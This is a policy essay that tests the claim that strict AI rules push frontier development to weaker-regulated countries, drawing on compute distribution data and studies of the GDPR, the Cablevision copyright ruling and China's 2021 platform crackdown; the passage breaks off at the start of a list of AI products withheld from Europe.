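# Does AI Regulation Shift Where Frontier Development Happens, and Does It Matter for Safety?

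## The claim that strict rules drive AI development abroad

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Some of it targets frontier development, the research and training that produce the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Lawmakers single out this work because the outcomes they fear most, such as help with biological weapons or a system its operators cannot control, would probably come from the most capable models first. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, do this work. They are rich and compete hard, and their product is software, which crosses borders easily. Critics of proposals to regulate them therefore often object that the companies will move the work somewhere with weaker rules and the world will be no safer.

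Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to carry out an activity in order to fall under weaker rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026), compares it to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. Marwala argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might likewise move development to a country with fewer restrictions, which would make avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage. The essay gives no example of an AI developer that has done this.

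In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes governments as competing with each other through their AI, privacy and intellectual property rules, while companies try to shape those rules in their own favor. On this account, both governments and companies weigh two risks against each other. When countries' rules differ, companies can choose the rules that suit them (arbitrage), but they may also have to comply with many incompatible regimes at once (fragmentation), which is expensive. Leaving one strict country does not solve the fragmentation problem.

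### Four links

In its strongest form the relocation claim is a chain:

1. A strict rule raises the cost of frontier development where it applies, through expense, delay or a ban on some of the work.
2. Developers move the work to avoid that cost.
3. The place they move to has weaker rules, and keeps them weak.
4. The world ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule, because the same models get built under less supervision.

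The argument requires all four steps to be true. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The cost of complying with a safety law may be small relative to what a frontier developer already spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* dataset, or close to $40 billion a year at that rate. If a safety law required $100 million a year in testing and paperwork, it would add a quarter of one percent to that spending. A three-month delay, however, could use up a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, and a ban on training above some size could matter more than any fee. Whether strict rules would push developers abroad therefore depends on what the rules require. It also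 depends on which companies bear the cost. Marwala points out that large technology firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff for dozens of regimes, while startups often cannot. A rule might therefore hurt startups without causing frontier developers to move.

The second link in the argument fails whenever moving costs a company more than staying. A company that dislikes a rule can instead comply, lobby against it, or keep developing a product in the same place without releasing it where the rule applies. It can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI has done, which costs far less than moving.

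The third link may not hold, because the destination may copy the rule or already have a similar one. The original rule may also still apply to the company after it moves, depending on how legislators wrote it.

People most often take the fourth link for granted. A company that moves might keep its safety practices, particularly if its customers want them. Or only part of the work might move. Economists call that share leakage, and a rule with some leakage can still do good. Even a rule that fails to improve safety overall may not reduce it. The rule does net harm only if the extra danger from the work that moved outweighs the safety gain from the work that stayed.

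One version of the claim is that a rule that slows American developers while their Chinese rivals carry on shifts the frontier towards China, even if no company relocates. This is a claim about competition, so evidence about relocation neither supports nor refutes it.

### What can move

People say that AI development "moves" when they mean quite different things:

- *Investment*: venture capital or data center money goes to another country.
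- *New startups*: founders set up elsewhere. Nothing existing moves, but the next generation of companies grows up abroad.
- *Legal seat*: the company incorporates or puts its headquarters somewhere else, sometimes with little more than a filing.
- *Staff*: researchers and engineers change country.
- *Training computers*: the company trains its models in data centers abroad, which it may own or rent.
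- *Testing*: the company tries out an unfinished product elsewhere. This matters a great deal for self-driving cars, which need roads, and less for a language model.
- *Product release*: customers in one country get the product late or never.

For frontier development, staff and training computers matter most, because they do the work. Investment matters with a delay, since it pays for both. New startups matter if one of them might reach the frontier, but few do. A company's legal seat affects which government can give it orders, but the company can change its seat without moving any researchers or chips. Withholding a release is a loss for users but doesn't move development.

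A company's headquarters and its production can be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where firms are headquartered and where production takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine recorded positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection is enough to show that a government has control. Similarly, news that an AI company has moved its headquarters is weak evidence of where it trains its models.

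### Rules that follow the product and rules that stay with the place

Whether moving helps a company at all depends on what triggers the rule.

Suppose a country requires a published safety test for any chatbot offered to its residents. This is a place-of-sale rule, which applies to anyone who offers a product in the market, wherever they made it. A company that moves its researchers, chips and headquarters overseas must still publish a test. It can avoid the requirement only if it stops serving the country, which it could do without moving anything.

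Suppose the country instead requires a license for any training run that uses more than 100,000 chips on its territory. This is a place-of-development rule, which applies only to work done inside the country. The company can rent chips abroad, train there without a license, and sell the model to the same residents as before.

The relocation claim is a strong objection only to rules that apply based on where a model is developed. A single law can contain both these and place-of-sale rules, so readers have to check each provision separately. Place-of-sale rules take effect only when a company offers a product, so they miss some earlier risks that worry lawmakers. Thieves could steal a model, or a company could use it internally for months before any customer sees it. A rule meant to cover that period has to regulate development itself, so the location of development matters again.

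How much a place-of-sale rule can achieve depends on the size of the market behind it. Few companies would redesign a model for a country of one million people. The European Union, with roughly 450 million, has more influence, and in 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the resulting spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply the EU's rule everywhere because maintaining one version of a product costs less than maintaining two, or other governments may copy the rule into their own law. Either would break the third link of the chain, since the places a company might move to would end up with similar standards. But companies won't apply the rule everywhere if a separate European version is cheap to make, or if they would rather withhold the product from Europe.

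### Where frontier development happens at the end of 2026

Frontier AI development is already spread very unevenly across countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

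| Developer | Computing used, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five are American companies or are owned by one, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The leading Chinese developers also count as frontier developers by the definition in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The table omits them partly because Epoch AI started with the industry it knew best, though it also believes these five had the most computing power.

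The location of AI chips can differ from the nationality of their users. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips are weaker models. Customs records are a poor guide to smuggling, which seems to have been extensive. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

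That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts global AI computing at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 18% of that is about 3.1 million. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, but it suggests that all the AI computing outside the United States and China comes to slightly less than OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used at the end of 2025. A company of Anthropic's size in that year would need well over a third of it, and other customers are already using those chips. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but as of May 2025, Epoch AI found that they played only marginal roles in large AI clusters.

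OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Renting makes relocation easier in one respect, because a company that rents has no data centers to sell and can in principle sign its next contract in another country. But the cloud companies are mostly American and most of their data centers are in the United States, which makes relocation harder.

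Spending and revenue follow a similar pattern. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang argues that high revenue lets American developers hire talented engineers from around the world, including many from China, who come for the pay, the computing and the chance to work with other strong researchers. If Wang is right, a developer that moved only its staff or only its computers would become less productive. The same article puts the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months. That is short enough for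 a long regulatory delay to matter, which is the best argument for the competition variant of the claim.

### Telling whether a rule was the cause

Companies and investors move between countries for many reasons, so a move that follows a new law is weak evidence that the law caused it. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated one.

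Suppose country A passes a strict AI law and its neighbor B does not. From the year before the law to the year after, the number of AI startups that investors fund stays at 200 in A and rises from 400 to 460 in B, an increase of 15%. If A would have grown at the same rate without the law, investors would have funded 230 startups there. The estimated effect of the law is A's change minus B's change, 0% − 15% = −15 percentage points, or 30 fewer funded startups.

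The method is reliable only if A and B would have moved together without the law. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but they cannot observe what A would have done without the law. The main problem is that rules arrive together with other changes. If B introduced a tax credit for startups the same year, or a recession hit A harder, the method still attributes the resulting difference to the law.

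Relocation also distorts the comparison, because each startup that moves lowers A's count and raises B's. Suppose that without the law both countries would have grown by 10%, to 220 and 440, and that the law pushed 20 startups from A to B. The result is again 200 and 460. The same four numbers would therefore appear if the law prevented 30 startups from forming and moved none, or if it moved 20 and prevented none. Only the second case supports the claim that development goes abroad, and telling the two apart takes data that follow individual companies or investors across the border.

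Statistical comparison is barely possible for frontier developers because there are too few of them, they are mostly in one country, and there is no similar group to compare them with. The evidence has to come from case histories that examine what moved and when, whether the company planned the move before the rule existed, and what else it stood to gain. Startups and their investors are numerous enough for statistics, and the best-studied case is what happened to them after Europe tightened its data protection law in 2018.

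## Europe's data protection law and investment in startups

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, meaning any information traceable to a living person, from a name to a phone's network address. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to use personal data. It must also keep the data secure, record what it does with them, report breaches promptly, and show, correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

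Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, explain that the GDPR binds companies established in the EU, wherever their customers live, and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A Berlin startup that moved to Texas would still have to comply for its European users, and would gain some freedom only in handling other users' data. The GDPR is therefore mostly a place-of-sale rule, which gives companies little reason to move abroad. Investors can avoid it more easily, by funding American startups that have no European users.

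### Fewer venture deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used the commercial database Crunchbase to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. Relative to the American trend, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount invested per deal fell by 39.6%. Jia, Jin and Wagman later published a longer journal study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), reports a 26.1% fall in the number of deals.

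| | 2018 working paper | 2021 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Source of deals | Crunchbase | Crunchbase and VentureXpert |
| Period | July 2017 to September 2018 | January 2014 to April 2019 |
| Time covered after enforcement began | About 4 months | About 11 months |
| Count | Weekly deals | Monthly deals |
| Change in EU deals relative to the US | −17.6% | −26.1% |

The article's larger estimate is more likely to come from its earlier starting point than from its longer follow-up. Its data begin more than two years before the EU enacted the law. The working paper's baseline is July 2017 to May 2018, when investors had already known about the law for more than a year. Deals for consumer startups dropped significantly between enactment and enforcement, and the working paper would have counted that loss as part of the normal level. The longer follow-up should have made the estimate smaller,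 because INFORMS reports that the effect was strongest in the first six months and the working paper covers only the first four. The second database also changed the mix of deals, since Crunchbase has relatively many of the earliest and smallest ones.

Both figures are imprecise. With a different statistical model, Jia and colleagues got a fall of 9.1% in the working paper instead of 17.6%. When they left out May 2018, they got 22.8%. It seems safer to say that the number of European deals fell by between a tenth and a quarter relative to American ones.

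The GDPR probably caused part of the fall in investment in European startups. Startups that depended most on personal data lost the most. INFORMS reports a fall of about 31% for data-related startups, and consumer startups did worse than those selling to businesses. But European startups working on privacy and data security received 50% more investments a month, according to *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, a report on the same study in the trade publication AdExchanger. A general slump in Europe would not obviously produce this pattern.

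It is also plausible that the law deterred investors. They had to check whether a startup complied with a law that no court had yet interpreted, and many startups depended on Apple, Google or Facebook, which announced their own compliance rules only around the time enforcement began. Complying could also be expensive. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. The median European deal in the 2018 working paper was worth only $1.42 million, so a typical startup must have spent far less than that, but even a small fraction of $1.7 million would have been a significant expense.

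It is harder to say how much of the fall the GDPR explains, because the estimates all compare Europe with somewhere else. AdExchanger reports that total investment in EU startups was flat from 2017 to 2018 while it grew by 50% in the United States and elsewhere. On those numbers, Europe ended up a third behind (100 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.67) entirely because investment grew elsewhere. The number of European deals did fall, by about a third according to AdExchanger, though its figures look rougher than the publisher's.

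A purely American boom cannot fully explain the gap. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and South Korea. But Brexit may also have held Europe back. The working paper counts Britain as part of the EU because the GDPR applied there. Britain was also negotiating its departure from the EU at the time, with an exit date of March 2019, and that could have deterred investors regardless of the privacy law.

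Anticipation could bias the estimates in either direction. Investors who knew the enforcement date might have hurried deals through before it, which would exaggerate the drop afterwards, or they might have pulled back early, which would hide some of the drop. The second seems more likely, because leaving out May 2018 made the estimated drop larger. If investors had rushed to close deals that month, leaving it out should have made the drop smaller.

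The effect also seems to have weakened with time. INFORMS reports that only some of it lasted beyond the first six months. The estimates in these venture studies extend no later than the end of 2019, and the pandemic then disrupted investment on both continents, so they don't measure where European startups stand today.

Later accounts have exaggerated these figures. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018) that investment had fallen by more than 50% since the GDPR. Combining 17.6% fewer deals with 39.6% less money per deal gives roughly that result (0.824 × 0.604 ≈ 0.50), but Jia and colleagues also estimated the fall in total money directly, and got 26.5%. Both numbers are relative to the United States, which ITIF's headline claim leaves out. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU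 VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) included the American comparison, but appears to have described the journal article's 26.1% fall in the number of deals as a fall in investment. It also gave the impression that the loss had lasted until 2025.

### American investors in European startups

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019) found in *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* that foreign investors pulled back from European startups more than local investors did, as would be expected if the GDPR made those startups riskier to judge from a distance. In their 2021 summary, they reported that, relative to the United States, investors from outside the EU made 22.2% fewer deals, those from another EU country 15.8% fewer, and those from the startup's own country 12.1% fewer.

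A fourth economist, Mario Leccese, joined the project for its June 2025 version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and estimated that American investors led 20.6% fewer deals in the EU after enforcement began and that the money in those deals fell by 13.2%. For European investors, the estimated fall in EU deals was 13.0%, which was not statistically significant, so the data were too noisy to tell whether they also pulled back.

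In the latest revision of *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), Jia is no longer an author and Yongjang Kyle Seo has joined. The paper now uses a triple-difference design, which compares industries as well as continents. For example, if American investors' deals in Europe fell by 30% in industries that rely heavily on personal data and by 10% in other industries, while their deals at home grew by 5% in both, the ordinary method would give an effect of −35 percentage points for the data-heavy industries and −15 for the others. The triple difference would be the gap between the two, −20 points.

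This comparison is a better test of whether the GDPR was the cause, because it cancels out anything that hurt all European industries equally, such as a weak economy or Brexit. But a boom confined to data-heavy startups in America would still look like a European loss.

With this method, Jin and colleagues find a relative fall of 19.2% in financing rounds with American investors and no European ones, in the European industries most exposed to the law. This is close to the earlier 20.6% but measures something narrower. Some of these Americans may have kept investing but taken on a European partner. The June version gives some support to this, since Jia and colleagues found that the probability of a European deal having both American and European investors rose by about 37%, mostly with the Americans in the junior role. In such a deal the American money stays in Europe, but the startup loses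 an American lead investor, along with that investor's contacts and experience. Jin and colleagues now stress access to foreign investors' leadership as well as to capital.

The pullback was modest in dollars. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), NBER's digest of the June version, which it also issued, puts the loss of American money at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback moderated over time. The think tank's 2025 commentary cited the GDPR alongside a cumulative gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture investment from 2015 to 2024. Even if American investors had withheld $1.6 billion every year from mid-2018 to the end of 2024, the total would be about $10 billion, or less than 1% of that gap. The full effect could be larger because this total excludes any money European investors withheld, but most of the gap must have other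 causes.

### Apps disappeared everywhere

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on products, as opposed to venture deals. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when enforcement began. By the end of that year, the number of apps on offer had fallen by about a third from a peak of 2.8 million. The rate at which new apps entered the store was also 47.2% lower after the GDPR than before.

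This study has no control group. The GDPR applies to any developer with European users, so Janßen and colleagues could not find an unaffected region. They tried comparing developers by country. Within a year, 42.1% of apps by EU developers had disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan.

That comparison weakens the claim that the GDPR caused the exits, because apps from distant countries disappeared at similar rates, and also disappeared from app stores outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues still attribute the exits to the GDPR because of their timing and the kind of app that left. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, 29.7% left within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. Google had also been removing apps for privacy violations, but its big policy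 changes came well before or well after the spike in exits. The evidence that the GDPR caused the exits looks fairly strong. The evidence that it reduced entry is weaker, because the number of new apps had begun to fall before enforcement. It kept falling afterwards, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020.

If the GDPR was the cause, though, the same figures suggest that developers had little to gain by relocating. European developers left the market at about the same rate as everyone else, so being based outside Europe offered no visible protection, as one would expect of a rule that covers apps used in Europe wherever their developers are. Some developers dropped apps instead. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app from the market because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

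Most of the apps that disappeared were of little value. Together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage, and developers had rarely updated them. The apps that developers never launched may be a more serious loss. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. Both declines were almost as large as the fall in new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the drop in launches also reduced the number of successful apps.

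Janßen and colleagues built a model to estimate how much the fall in new apps reduces consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them. If nobody can predict which apps will succeed, consumer surplus eventually falls by 32%. If developers have slight foresight, enough for the model to match the figures on successful apps, it falls by 17.5%. Both estimates describe a distant future in which every app dates from after the GDPR. They assume that the law caused the whole fall in new apps, and they leave out the benefit of better privacy. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier decline.

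### Less data, slightly higher costs

Established companies stayed in business and changed how they worked. Demirer and colleagues, in a paper revised in February 2026, used a large cloud computing provider's records to study 37,304 of its business customers. They compared companies that used only European data centers with similar American companies in the same industries. Two years after enforcement began, the European companies stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computation than the comparison implied. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows a steady decline, to about −35% in the seventh quarter. Companies were still adjusting when the effect on American investors was already fading.

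Having a quarter less data cost these companies little. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22.4% on average. But data make up a small part of most companies' spending, so production costs rose by only 0.62% for software companies, 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturers. That still adds up to €18.1 billion a year across all EU companies in those industries.

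These percentages cover only costs that grow with the amount of data, not fixed costs such as a data protection officer, who costs about the same whether a company has ten thousand users or ten million. The study also finds that larger companies saw smaller increases. Fixed costs could therefore explain how a law that added less than 1% to the costs of established companies still made investors wary of new ones.

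For an established software company, 0.62% of production costs is a very weak reason to move abroad, especially since the GDPR would still apply to its European customers. The study cannot rule out that some companies moved data, because it excludes those that already had data centers on both sides of the Atlantic. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that these companies could most easily have shifted storage to America. They did check whether companies had merely switched to a rival cloud provider, and found similar results among those that used only one.

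### Lost entry and relocation

A comparison of startup counts cannot distinguish lost entry, where founders give up an idea, from relocation, where they set up the company in San Francisco instead of Paris. The difference matters for safety because, if the startup would have done something dangerous, lost entry removes that danger, while relocation puts it under another country's rules. An American company that would have existed anyway may also gain the customers that a startup would have had if it had formed, in which case the American company grows but no work moves.

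Jia and colleagues raised this problem in 2018. They could not tell whether the missing investment had gone to American startups or investors had become reluctant to invest anywhere. If it went to America, the comparison counts it twice and overstates the effect on Europe. They also noted that lower investment could be good for society if the startups that were never founded would have done harm.

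American investors may have moved some of their money from European startups to American ones. A chart in the NBER digest shows them making about 200 deals a month in American startups in 2014 and about 350 after the GDPR, while their deals in European startups fell from around 80 to 50. Even if all 30 lost European deals became American ones, they would account for only a fifth of the growth in American deals. Something else must explain the rest, and it might have drawn American investors away from Europe even without the GDPR.

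If American startups had received all of the $1.6 billion that American investors withheld from Europe, the gain would barely show in total US venture investment. That investment averages 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $140 billion a year based on 2018 GDP of about $20 trillion, so an extra $1.6 billion would add about 1%. European investors do not seem to have moved their money to the United States instead, since the number of deals they made fell there as well as in Europe.

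Investors can switch to a different company without the first one moving. None of these studies follows founders or companies across borders or gives direct evidence that the GDPR made any of them leave. In June 2025, Jia and colleagues conjectured that promising European startups may relocate in the long run to find better financing. Deal databases could hide such moves. If a database lists only a company's current headquarters, a startup that moved from Paris to New York in 2019 will look American from its first funding round. Company registers and records of where founders live would be better sources. A patent study from the London School of Economics does not settle the question, because its result for the GDPR reverses when the researchers filter patents for quality.

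The GDPR is decent evidence that a strict rule can reduce the number of new companies and products, but weak evidence that such a rule drives development abroad. Even the first finding may not apply to frontier AI, because the studies cover small companies that needed outside money and could not spread the cost of compliance over many customers. Frontier developers are in neither position. The findings on apps do suggest one way lost entry could matter at the frontier. If nobody can predict which AI startup will become important, a rule that prevents many startups from forming might prevent an important one. The rule would then have reduced development rather than moved it abroad.

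Jia and colleagues saw a danger that governments would undercut each other. A country whose investors send a lot of money abroad may keep more of it at home when other countries adopt strict rules. Each government might then prefer lax rules, even if all would be better off under a strict common standard. They compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

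Many countries have followed Europe's example on privacy law. By early 2022, 157 countries had laws on data security and privacy, according to figures that Demirer and colleagues cite, although some of those laws are older than the GDPR. California, the obvious place for a European technology startup to go, adopted its own privacy law on June 28, 2018, five weeks after the EU began enforcing the GDPR. Its law is weaker and lets companies collect data unless the customer opts out.

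## Platform rules and what companies did in response

Companies had little to gain by moving to escape the GDPR, because it covers anyone who serves Europeans. Some other rules for internet businesses were easier to escape. In 2008 an American court protected online storage services from copyright claims, while French and German courts protected them less, so founders and investors could benefit by choosing the United States. China's campaign against its large internet companies was harder to avoid, because a business that depends on Chinese consumers cannot easily serve them from another country, though its investors can put their money into a different industry. The EU's Digital Markets Act is even harder to avoid, since a company can escape it only by keeping a product out of Europe.

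### A copyright ruling that helped American cloud companies

In 2006 the American cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's own servers instead of in a box under the television. Film and television companies sued for copyright infringement and won in March 2007, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed the decision in August 2008. The case affected far more than television, because any company that stores customers' files could have faced similar claims. Investors also had reason to worry, because record companies had sued the backers of the music-sharing service Napster, who settled for probably more than $100 million.

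*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) estimates how the Cablevision ruling affected venture investment in cloud computing. It measures the share of all information technology venture investment that went to 243 cloud computing companies between 2006 and 2010. After the ruling, that share rose by 2.57 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. The paper estimates the extra American investment at $728 million to about $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

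These estimates depend heavily on what would have happened without the ruling. American cloud companies raised an average of $131.0 million a quarter before it and $184.7 million after, a gain of about $540 million over the ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate is larger than that gain, which implies that cloud investment would otherwise have fallen, as technology investment in general did during the financial crisis. If it had instead grown by 27% without the ruling, as EU cloud investment did, the ruling would account for only about $180 million. EU cloud companies raised just $7.0 million a quarter before the ruling, about the size of a single first-round investment at the time, so a handful of deals could change the result.

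Other comparisons make a real effect likely, whatever its size. Shares of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over the day of the ruling and the day after. Investment rose in companies that rent out storage, which faced the greatest copyright risk, but it didn't change significantly in companies that sell ready-made software online, and it didn't rise in internet companies generally. In a comparison that doesn't rely on the European figures, Lerner and Rafert found an additional increase for cloud companies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the Second Circuit's decisions are binding.

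Lerner and Rafert's results for France and Germany are much weaker. They report that cloud investment there fell relative to the rest of the EU after courts ruled against similar recording services. But neither country had any recorded cloud investment for at least two years before its first ruling. French investment rose from zero to $0.45 million a quarter, which counts as a relative decline only because investment elsewhere in the EU grew by more.

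The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, helped fund the research, along with Harvard Business School and an academic network in Toulouse. IP-Watch (2011) noted that the group's members included Google and Microsoft, which stood to gain from weaker copyright liability. CCIA promoted the study as useful to lawmakers considering that liability. CCIA's involvement doesn't invalidate the findings, but it is a reason to report the lower figures alongside the $1.3 billion one.

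European cloud investment also rose after the ruling, so there is no sign that the American gain drew investment away from Europe. Lerner and Rafert mention one startup, Aereo, that seems to have chosen its location for legal reasons. Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet, and it set up in New York with a service designed around the Cablevision decision. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014. A new company can choose a location for legal reasons much more easily than an established one can move.

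### China's campaign against its internet platforms

In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation in a speech. Antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, which took effect on February 7, 2021, restricted practices such as favoring a platform's own products and buying up smaller companies. That April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.

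Some investors expected the campaign to help startups. Zhou Xiang of the investment bank China Renaissance said in Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021) that venture capitalists had been dropping deals because they feared a tech giant might enter the same market, and that the new rules had eased this fear.

Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, found the opposite. They compared 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DiDi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence with 127 where none of them did, over the year before and the year after the guidelines took effect. Their figures exclude the six platforms' own investments and count each investor in a deal separately.

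| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, affected industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New startups, affected industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New startups, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

After adjusting for seasonal patterns and lasting differences between industries, Rong and colleagues estimated that the affected industries had 26.7% fewer investments and 18.7% fewer new startups than they would otherwise have had. The journal version is *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2025). *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary of the journal version by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, gives lower figures of 22.7% and 17.4%.

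The number of investments across all 168 industries rose by about a quarter that year, so there was no nationwide slump in that number. A slump should largely cancel out in the comparison anyway, because both groups of industries are in mainland China. Most of the gap between the groups comes from growth in the industries without large platforms, and the 10% fall in the affected industries was not statistically significant. The campaign seems to have kept the affected industries from sharing in that growth.

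Startup formation, by contrast, fell everywhere. The number of new companies dropped by a third even in industries where the platforms had little presence, so the campaign can explain only part of the halving in other industries. Some of the general fall may not be real, because databases often add a startup only when it raises money and so miss many of the newest ones.

Regulators moved to limit foreign stock listings later, in July 2021. Days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, they opened a cybersecurity review of it, and then proposed to review foreign listings by any company with data on more than a million users. That could discourage venture investors, who often make their money when a company lists. But Rong and colleagues found a larger fall in investments, about 33%, when they used only the six months on either side of the guidelines, a window that ends in July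 2021. Limits on listings can't have caused most of that fall. They may well have contributed later, and the full-year estimate cannot separate their effect from that of the guidelines.

In July 2021, the government also banned much of the private tutoring industry from making a profit. Leaving out six education industries reduced the estimates to about 25% for investments and 15% for new startups. The trade war with the United States may also have contributed. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that private venture funds invested less in the Chinese industries most exposed to the trade war. Those were probably more often manufacturers than consumer internet companies. If so, the trade war reduced investment in the comparison group and made the campaign's effect look smaller than it was.

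The gap in investment opened in February 2021, the first month of the guidelines. Venture deals usually take months to arrange, so investors were probably reacting to the whole campaign, including the events of late 2020, and not just the guidelines. The data end in January 2022, so they cannot show how much the campaign contributed to later weakness in Chinese venture capital.

Little of this looks like relocation. Rong and colleagues report in their summary that the fall does not appear to come from investors moving their money abroad. Early-stage investors became more cautious, and founders chose businesses less like those of the large platforms. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, found that an earlier Chinese data security law, enacted in 2016, also reduced venture investment considerably. The pattern is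 similar to the one after the GDPR, and the evidence has a similar gap, because Rong and colleagues leave out companies set up outside mainland China. A founder who left for Singapore therefore looks the same in their data as one who gave up.

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites the study as evidence against laws like Europe's Digital Markets Act. But China never published a list of the platforms its guidelines covered and began fining companies within months, whereas the EU named the companies it would regulate and gave them six months to comply. If uncertainty was what deterred Chinese investors, as Rong and colleagues believe, the European law should deter fewer investors.

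### AI products withheld from Europe

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a place-of-sale rule for the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It requires them to give rivals access on equal terms. For example, if Apple's assistant can read a user's messages and operate other apps, rival assistants must be able to do the same.

Companies have responded by delaying AI products in Europe or withholding them altogether. They have cited data protection law as well as the DMA. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI itself, placed no duties on general-purpose models until August 2025. These are some of the best-known cases:

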